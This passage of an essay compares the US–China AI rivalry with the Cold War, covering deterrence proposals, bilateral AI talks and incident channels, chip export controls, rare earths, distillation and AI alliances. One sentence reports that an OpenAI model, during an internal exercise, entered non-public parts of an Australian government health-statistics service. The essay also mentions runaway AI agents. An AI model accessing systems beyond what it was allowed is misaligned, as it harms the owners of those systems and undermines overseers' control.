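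Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise further objections in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state may not be able to tell how close its rival is to superintelligence. Even if it can, it may doubt that sabotage would do more than delay the project.

David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more sympathetic. In *Refining MAIM* (2025) he asks what the idea would need to meet the normal conditions for deterrence. He mainly wants an earlier and clearer red line. If states wait until AI is rapidly improving itself, they may have too little time to notice and respond, so he argues that they should react to earlier steps that outsiders can observe. But earlier steps also look more like ordinary business, and a government that treated every very large data centre as a bid for dominance would be threatening most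 of the AI industry.

Doubt about retaliation matters more for MAIM than for nuclear deterrence. A defender of MAIM can answer that nuclear deterrence worked even though its lines were vague too and nobody was certain of retaliation. But a state whose nuclear attack failed would lose its cities, while a state whose bid for superintelligence failed would lose some data centres and some time. A successful bid might let it dominate the world. By the formula for deterrence, if the gain is nine times the loss, the probability of effective sabotage has to be above 90% before the bid stops being worthwhile.

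For sabotage to work, the rival has to notice the project, be willing to attack it and do enough damage. If each of these has a 70% chance, sabotage has a 34% chance of working. For a 90% chance of success, each would need to be about 97% likely. The rival could also make the project riskier to pursue by threatening a wider war, but that threat is harder to believe.

These figures assume that leaders expect to gain from superintelligence. As in the two-state game, fear of losing control lowers the expected gain, so a modest threat would be enough to deter them. But that fear is also a reason to stop without any threat, so MAIM would work best on the governments that least need deterring.

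MAIM also conflicts with the arrangement Baum and his colleagues suggested, in which threats of retaliation protect AI infrastructure, because MAIM depends on that infrastructure remaining open to attack. A state that expected sabotage would defend its data centres better, and its rival might then decide to strike before the defences were ready. The incentives Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe may be real, and they could lead to attacks even if they never produce a stable balance.

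### The hotline and the first arms limits

The superpowers began to supplement deterrence with agreements after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between the two capitals, known as the "hotline". During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israel attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft to help the ship. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

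In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. They also signed a treaty restricting missile defenses, which could have protected a state that struck first. Neither country had to admit inspectors. Each counted the other's launchers by satellite and promised not to interfere with the satellites or deliberately hide the restricted weapons from them.

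The agreement limited launchers but not warheads. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. Limits on AI could fail in the same way if developers improved whatever the limits did not cover.

Equality between the superpowers also affected whether they could reach agreements. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aimed to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to prevent that spread. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

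By this reasoning, China would probably reject an agreement that preserved an American lead. But a country a few months behind has less to lose from a freeze than the Soviet Union did in 1946, when its first bomb was three years away. If American laboratories pulled far ahead, an agreement would be harder to reach.

### American and Chinese talks on AI, 2024–2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already said this by itself in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The promise demanded little of either government, since neither was known to be planning anything else and neither could check the other's launch system. But it did make it more awkward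 for either government to automate the decision openly.

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, first in Beijing, then in Washington and Shenzhen. AI was formally part of the talks by September. Shortly before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. According to the Hong Kong site Now Finance, Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, including runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups.

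At the summit the leaders agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short announcement by China's state news agency, put the next round in November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that commentators compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but warns that nobody had said which incidents would count. By mid-November the governments had still not published a threshold for alerts, named the staff or explained what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

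An incident in June 2026 shows why a threshold is hard to set. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company was American and the victim was a third country, so it is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese officials would have had to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. Christopher LaRoche, cited in EconoTimes, warns that the United States and China have not agreed on which incidents call for a warning or how to respond to one, so either could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

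A message through the channel might not settle the matter. In 1967 Soviet forces could check Johnson's message by watching the American aircraft. But a network intrusion by a runaway agent can look exactly like one that a spy agency ordered, and the government responsible would call either one an accident. The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

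**The Shenzhen meeting.** Before the November round, Bessent said the two governments would share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced models. China's public summary of the agenda mentioned only general risks and benefits.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, but it is unclear whether their officials held the planned round of the dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a session, and Bessent did not describe one when he listed the trip's achievements the next day. Neither government has published shared testing methods or rules for the incident channel.

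Bessent did report an understanding between Trump and Xi, who he says ruled out launching any "major military operation" without "a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters story in AsiaOne, 2026). This is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

The Chinese news agency Xinhua, by contrast, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but did not mention military operations. The two accounts are compatible, and Xi may have preferred a general principle to a specific promise. But there is no joint text, and China has not publicly accepted the commitment that Bessent described.

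His wording is also vague. "Major" operations could exclude a single drone strike or the automatic defence of a ship, and a human can be "involved" by approving a list of targets without having time to read it. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The talks are still at the stage the superpowers had reached in 1963, when they could warn each other but had not limited any weapons. They also depend on relations in other fields, because the same officials are negotiating on both AI and tariffs. At the September summit the leaders extended their truce in the trade war by only two months. If the truce ends, the AI dialogue could end too.

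Small technical exchanges may be the easiest next step. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with information that reveals nothing sensitive. Jeffrey Ding's research, which Hatz summarises, supports this approach. Ding studied American attempts to help the Soviet Union, Russia and China make their nuclear weapons and materials safer. Help with complex technologies required a high degree of trust, because the experts had to work together more and each side risked revealing more. Methods for controlling AI are likely to be complex, so sharing them would probably require a high degree of trust too.

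### What inspectors could count

An arms limit needs a quantity that both sides can measure. Several quantities could serve for AI, but none works as well as the number of missile launchers did.

| Quantity | How a rival could check it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factory records, sales records and inspections | Smuggled chips, and what the known chips are doing |
| Compute used in training | Inspections of data centres and their records | Better methods that need less compute |
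| Scores on tests | Running the model | Private models, and abilities outside the tests |
| Success in predicting text | Running the model on new text | Abilities learned by practising tasks |

Chips are the closest equivalent to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons, because few companies can make them and advanced AI needs them in large numbers. *Chips for Peace* (2024), a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz describes, would have a group of states regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and deny chips to countries outside the group. The comparison with uranium is imperfect because banks, hospitals and universities all use AI chips, while very few civilian users need highly enriched uranium. China might also see the plan as another Baruch Plan if the United States and its allies wrote the rules.

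Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors inside the building could learn more from records of chip use, but their access could expose trade secrets, and possibly military ones.

A limit on training compute would weaken as methods improved. If developers learned each year to get the same result with a third of the compute, after two years a fixed limit would allow models that would take nine times as much compute to train with today's methods. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that better methods have contributed more than anything else to recent progress, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have usually been too high. If outsiders misjudge a company that sells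 its models openly, estimates of a secret project would probably be less accurate, although an intelligence agency might have better sources.

**OpenAI's proposal.** The alternative is to measure what the models can do. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure.

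Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next word. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and the passage has *N* words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A perplexity of eight means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and it has fallen fairly smoothly as developers have trained larger models, so it could give earlier warning than a test that models suddenly learn to pass.

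Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for example when a program it has written works. A model can get much better at programming this way without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Developers would then be doing what the superpowers did after 1972, when they kept to the limit on launchers but added warheads.

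A developer would need little skill to game the measure. They could spread a model's probabilities more evenly across words without changing which word is most likely. The model's perplexity would rise, but most of its answers would stay the same.

Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models predicted text better than people. Those models were far worse than people at most useful work, so a lead over humans in perplexity is weak evidence by itself of what a model can do.

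Altman and Brockman addressed their proposal to laboratories, but two governments could use the same measure if each could test the other's models. Testing would currently be easier for the United States, because Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and anyone can calculate its perplexity. China would have to trust American companies' figures or ask for access to their most valuable secrets. Neither country could check a model that the other's laboratories used only internally, unless it had inspectors or spies inside them.

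## Trade, chips and the attempt to cut a rival off

American and Chinese officials discuss AI and tariffs in the same talks because their countries still trade heavily. People who object to calling the rivalry a cold war most often point to this trade. The United States and the Soviet Union traded so little that hostility cost their companies almost nothing, whereas many American and Chinese companies would struggle to replace the goods they buy from each other.

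### Trade with the Soviet Union and with China

In 1985 the United States exported $2.4 billion of goods to the Soviet Union and imported $0.4 billion, according to Cameron, Pogany and colleagues (1986) in *45th Quarterly Report to the Congress and the Trade Policy Committee*. The exports were mainly grain, so they rose and fell with Soviet purchases. American wheat sales to the Soviet Union dropped from $1.2 billion in 1984 to $159 million in 1985, and total American exports to the country fell by a quarter. The Soviet Union did not rely on trade with the United States, which made up 0.9% of Soviet trade in 1987 and 2.4% in 1989, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Soviet oil exports drop in volume and value* (1990).

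Trade with China is far larger. The table combines the 1985 figures with goods data from the U.S. Census Bureau and BEA's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, Annual Revision* (2026) and 2025 totals from USAFacts' *What is the value of US trade with China?* The 2025 totals include services.

| Trade | US exports | US imports | Share of all US trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, goods, 1985 | $2.4 billion | $0.4 billion | 0.5% |
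| China, goods, 2024 | $143 billion | $440 billion | 11% |
| China, goods and services, 2025 | $164 billion | $332 billion | 6.4% |

Even the lowest figure for China is about 12 times the Soviet share, but trade with China is shrinking. Tariffs briefly passed 100% in 2025, and American imports of Chinese goods fell by 30% that year, according to Black Belt News Network's *The US trade deficit in goods widened in 2025*. This cut China's share of American goods imports from 13.5% to about 9%.

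Chinese exporters found other customers. Their sales to Africa rose by 26% in 2025 and their sales to Southeast Asia by 13%, according to WTOP's *China had record $1.2 trillion trade surplus in 2025* (2026). The United States bought 11% of China's exports that year, down from 19% in 2018, according to S&P Global.

The objection is right about the volume of trade, but volume is a poor measure of dependence. An American shop can replace a Chinese toy supplier within months, while a carmaker that runs out of Chinese rare-earth magnets may have to stop its assembly line. Heavy trade also did not prevent war between Britain and Germany in 1914. If Copeland is right that leaders act on the trade they expect, a large volume of trade that both governments are trying to reduce may be less reassuring than a small, stable one.

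### Weaponised interdependence

The 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how states exploit such dependence. Networks for payments, data and manufacturing tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut a rival out. In 2012, for example, the Belgian company SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

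Shutting a rival out also gives it a reason to build a substitute. Suppose a country would lose *L* if its supplier cut it off, and that a home-made alternative would cost *K* more than imports. If *p* is the probability of a cut-off, the alternative is worth building when

*p* > *K* / *L*.

If a cut-off would lose a country $100 billion and building its own supply would cost an extra $20 billion, building makes sense once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 20%. A country that has never faced a cut-off might put the chance at 5% and keep importing. After the first one, it will expect others, and it may keep building even if the supplier resumes sales.

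A chokepoint therefore lasts longest where a substitute is hardest to make. China already has companies that can design good AI chips, but none that sells a machine like ASML's for printing them. ASML needed about two decades and hundreds of specialised suppliers to develop its machine.

### How CoCom worked and leaked

The Cold War's main attempt to deny technology to a rival was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris in 1950. Its members were most of the NATO countries and Japan. They agreed on lists of restricted goods without a treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own export licences. A company that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc needed an exception, which any member could block.

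The need for unanimity gave Washington a veto over its allies' sales but also let the allies resist new restrictions. Western European governments, which traded more with the East, obtained much shorter lists in 1954 and again in 1958. Members could also favour one communist country over another. Cameron and colleagues describe a 1985 decision that exempted sales to China from CoCom review in 27 of the list's 120 categories. The United States then valued China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. American exports of machinery and transport equipment to China had already more than doubled that year, to $1.9 billion.

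The best-known leak came from two companies in member states. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the computers that controlled them. Toshiba Machine got its licence by describing the equipment as a simpler model. The sale became public in 1987, and Congress punished both companies. It is uncertain how much the sale helped the Soviet navy, because Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived.

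Soviet spies also bought or stole Western designs. The Soviet bloc's main family of computers in the 1970s copied the IBM System/360, which IBM announced in 1964. Copying saved effort but kept Soviet engineers years behind, since IBM had newer machines by the time a copy worked.

When the United States tried to control its allies' companies directly, the allies refused to comply. In 1982 President Reagan forbade European companies to supply a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that used American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their pipeline contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban within five months.

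### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration required companies to get licences to sell China the most capable AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. The rules also apply to foreign companies through the "foreign direct product rule", which treats some goods made abroad as American if their makers used American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines or software, so TSMC needs permission from Washington to make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer. The United States had used the same method against Huawei in 2020.

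Washington has more power over chipmaking than it had over the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. A European turbine maker could finish its contract with parts it already had, but a chip factory needs a constant supply of American spare parts and service. The United States still needed its allies to restrict machines that contain less American technology, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan added their own controls on chipmaking equipment.

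The rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillion operations the chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H200 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that both had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as fast as its best chip in most AI work but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the government dropped the data-exchange condition, so the rule now covered the H800, and added a test of a chip's performance relative to its area. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20.

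| Nvidia chip | TPP | Data exchange (gigabytes a second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | Restricted in April 2025, then allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Case by case from January 2026 |

The United States both tightened and loosened its chip export controls in 2025. In January, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April, then agreed in August to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue.

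Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one in another country. The US government closed this large gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H200s, to companies headquartered in China. The limit applies worldwide, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

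The same rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. It also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on. Washington is having to restrict exports to more countries to maintain its controls on one rival, much as it did in 1985, when new regulations let the Defense Department review some exports to friendly countries in case the goods went on to the Soviet bloc.

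### The H200 dispute

While tightening these rules, the Trump administration was trying to sell China a chip with almost seven times the TPP of the H20. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* lists the conditions. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many H200s as it sold at home, an American laboratory had to check each shipment, and buyers had to certify that they would not use the chips for military purposes. The US government would take 25%. It collected this as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

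Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the H200 was a generation behind the company's best chips and that sales to China would keep revenue and jobs in America. He and other opponents of controls also say restrictions speed up China's effort to make its own chips. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the sales dangerous and a threat to America's lead. Officials disagreed less openly. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of the bureau that enforces the controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

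By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* notes that none had received any, because Beijing was restricting the purchases. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips arrived in August under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reports that the companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

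On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia's sales of licensed chips were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval. If the $2.4 billion had covered all the stored chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price, so Nvidia had probably not yet booked most of them as sales.

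Nvidia gave no reason for stopping. The most likely reason is Beijing's restrictions, which are also good evidence for Farrell and Newman's argument. The United States offered to reopen most of the supply, but the Chinese government held its companies back from accepting. After four years of changing American rules, Beijing had little reason to think the offer would last. It may also have been bargaining for better chips, so its refusal doesn't prove that it no longer wants American chips.

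### China's controls on rare earths

China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts for magnets, lasers and other parts. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began to require an export licence for seven of the metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets in electric cars and missiles withstand heat. In May 2026 rare-earth exports were still about half what they had been before the restrictions, according to The Next Web.

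In October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths and on some processing technology, battery materials and industrial diamonds. For the first time it also claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China was using the approach of the American foreign direct product rule against the United States. It also said it would review case by case any exports for use in the most advanced chips or in AI with military potential.

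Trump and Xi met in South Korea soon afterwards, and China suspended the October controls for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China has since extended the suspension by two months, to January 10, 2027. The licences of April 2025 remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China's separate suspension of restrictions on selling gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States lasts until January 27, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

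China's power over rare earth supplies also weakens when China uses it, but slowly. After China held back rare earths from Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, the Japanese government paid for mines and processing elsewhere. Over more than a decade, Japan's dependence on China for rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60%. In 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in the American producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. Until such projects produce enough, the United States and China can each seriously damage the other's industry, whereas the Soviet Union never had comparable power over American manufacturers.

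### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt comes from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese internet companies were still trying to buy H200s in 2026, when the chip was about two years old, which suggests that domestic chips were scarce or inferior. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and some private estimates were several times higher. Even if the higher estimates are right, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be a large addition to China's supply.

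Chinese models have still stayed within months of American ones. DeepSeek, the usual example, reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on only 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 around the 2022 rule and could legally sell it to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence that the first version of the rule was badly drawn than that the controls had failed, though many commentators took it as proof of failure.

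A stricter rule would not have had an immediate effect either. Chips last for years, and Chinese companies had stockpiled them, smuggled them and rented them abroad. The full effect of the controls may appear only when those chips become outdated. The controls may have had an effect even if the gap stayed steady, because China might have caught up without them.

A shortage of chips may have pushed Chinese developers to use them more efficiently. This effect is easy to exaggerate, because American labs with far more chips have also found much better methods, as Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress shows.

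The evidence for faster substitution is strongest in chip design and sales. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. James reports that Chinese chips were taking over that market by August 2026. In 2024 the Chinese government set up a third national chip fund, of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Made in China 2025 shows that Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the 2022 controls. But the controls changed the behaviour of private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which had preferred Nvidia's chips and now had to help Huawei and other domestic makers improve theirs.

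In 2023, SMIC surprised American officials by making a fairly advanced phone chip for Huawei with older ASML machines. Those machines have to print the finest patterns in several passes, which raises costs and ruins more chips. China has no commercial replacement for extreme-ultraviolet lithography. Export controls have therefore probably slowed Chinese AI somewhat so far, while creating competitors that could make later controls on finished chips useless. Limits on chipmaking machines seem likely to stay effective for longer.

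### Training on American models' outputs

A developer that lacks chips can save some of the work with a technique called distillation. It sends a rival's strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Laboratories routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of use, and companies can hide it by spreading the questions over many accounts.

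By May 2026 three major American developers had reported such attempts, according to CSIS. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials answered the charge in talks that July by defending distillation as a standard technique. On September 8 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

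Both governments have a point. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but that does not excuse a company that breaks a contract or uses false accounts. The more important disagreement is over how much it has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side's answer suits its interests, and nobody outside the Chinese companies can see how much of their training data came from American models.

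There are reasons to doubt the American view. A model that imitates another can come close to it but cannot easily surpass it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on one of Artificial Analysis' nine tests. A company that distills a model also needs many chips of its own to train on that model's answers and to serve its customers. But distillation could explain why Chinese models do better on familiar public tests than on private ones, since a model that imitates answers may learn the common tasks best.

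Soviet engineers needed a machine, its manuals and years of work to copy IBM's computers, whereas a Chinese developer can start copying an American model within hours of its release by querying it over the internet. American companies could protect their models by keeping them private, but then they couldn't sell access to them.

### Which goods are separating

The two economies are separating fastest in advanced technology. American imports of advanced technology products from China fell from $112 billion in 2024 to $62 billion in 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau and BEA, while those from Taiwan doubled to $163 billion. Much of the growth from Taiwan is due to the AI boom, since American companies buy their AI servers there. Imports from India and Thailand also rose steeply.

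Some of this separation is only apparent. American imports from Vietnam reached a record $194 billion in 2025, according to BEA's *Annual 2025 Press Highlights* (2026), and China's shipments to Vietnam grew by nearly 23%, according to S&P Global. Factories in Vietnam assemble many products from Chinese parts, so American buyers may still depend on China without buying from it directly. The totals don't show how much of the new trade consists of such products.

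American sales of advanced technology to China rose slightly in 2025, from $43 billion to $45 billion, despite the limits on AI chips, because the category also includes aircraft, medical equipment and less advanced chips. The governments have restricted particular products rather than advanced technology as a whole. The United States has also banned Chinese software in internet-connected cars since March 2026, because officials fear that the cars could collect data for the Chinese state.

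Trade in ordinary consumer goods is moving away from China too, but mainly because of tariffs, which a trade deal could lower. The two countries have separated least in rare earths, since neither government can yet do without the other as supplier or customer. Overall, China still accounts for a far larger share of American trade than the Soviet Union did. If trade between the United States and China fell by 30% every year, as American imports from China did in 2025, and other American trade stayed the same, China's share would take about seven years to fall to the Soviet level.

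## Allied blocs and states that refuse to choose

The United States and China are each gathering partners for AI, as the superpowers gathered allies after 1945. But few of these partners have promised much, and Kazakhstan has joined both groups.

A bloc is a group of states that have committed to act together and separately from a rival. An alignment is looser, because a state usually supports one side but has made no firm promise and can easily change course. Hedging means keeping useful ties with both rivals to avoid depending on either.

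### What the Cold War groupings required

Under the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, NATO members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, though each decides for itself what help to give. The Warsaw Pact of 1955 had a similar clause. The two alliances differed more in how they treated members that disagreed. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's joint command and told American troops to leave France, but France stayed in the alliance. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, Soviet troops overthrew its government within days.

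The Non-Aligned Movement, which 25 countries founded in Belgrade in 1961, had no treaty and no common defence. It mainly required members to stay out of military alliances tied to the superpowers' rivalry. Members could take help from either side, and some played one off against the other. Egypt got Soviet money for the Aswan High Dam after the United States withdrew its offer.

### The American export programme

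The American AI Exports Program binds companies rather than states. Trump ordered it in July 2025 and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. Its official name now uses "SI" instead of "AI", for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for the technology. The department chooses consortia of companies that can sell a foreign customer a complete system in five layers: hardware, data, models, security and applications.

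The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules. At least 51% of the hardware's value should come from the United States, and Americans should normally own most of any company whose models are in the package. Companies from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners. The Commerce Department will not accept Chinese open-weight models either. It allows some Chinese hardware if the consortium discloses it, probably because few suppliers could equip a data centre without any.

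In exceptional cases, a foreign company can provide the main hardware or the models, but only in a package for its own country. France, for example, could in principle buy an American package built around models from the French company Mistral. This exception makes the programme more attractive to governments that want their own AI industry.

Companies had submitted 78 applications to the American AI exports program by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on November 16, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). American diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers, and the sellers get faster export reviews and referrals for federal financing, but none of this guarantees a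 licence, a loan or a customer. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. The program's success depends on whether the packages win customers who would otherwise have bought Chinese systems, which can't be judged from a list of approved sellers.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group of states that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from the Washington research institute ITIF, lists seven founders: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the founding declaration had 25 signatories. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), another 2026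 text, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35 signatories, who favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains almost no obligations. Its signatories "encourage", "believe" and "seek", and intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices. It sets no deadlines, penalties or procedure for leaving. It criticises overcapacity and dumping, which are standard American complaints about Chinese industry, but does not name China. Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* is broadly sympathetic but records the criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

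On November 15, 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. They proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, could not establish that the government had spent any of the fund or chosen anyone to build the cargo system.

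Singapore was one of the ten signatories. Four days later it became one of the five countries that need American licences for advanced chips. In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the US government threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. American law therefore requires far more of Singapore than Pax Silica does, and would even if Singapore had never joined.

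### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

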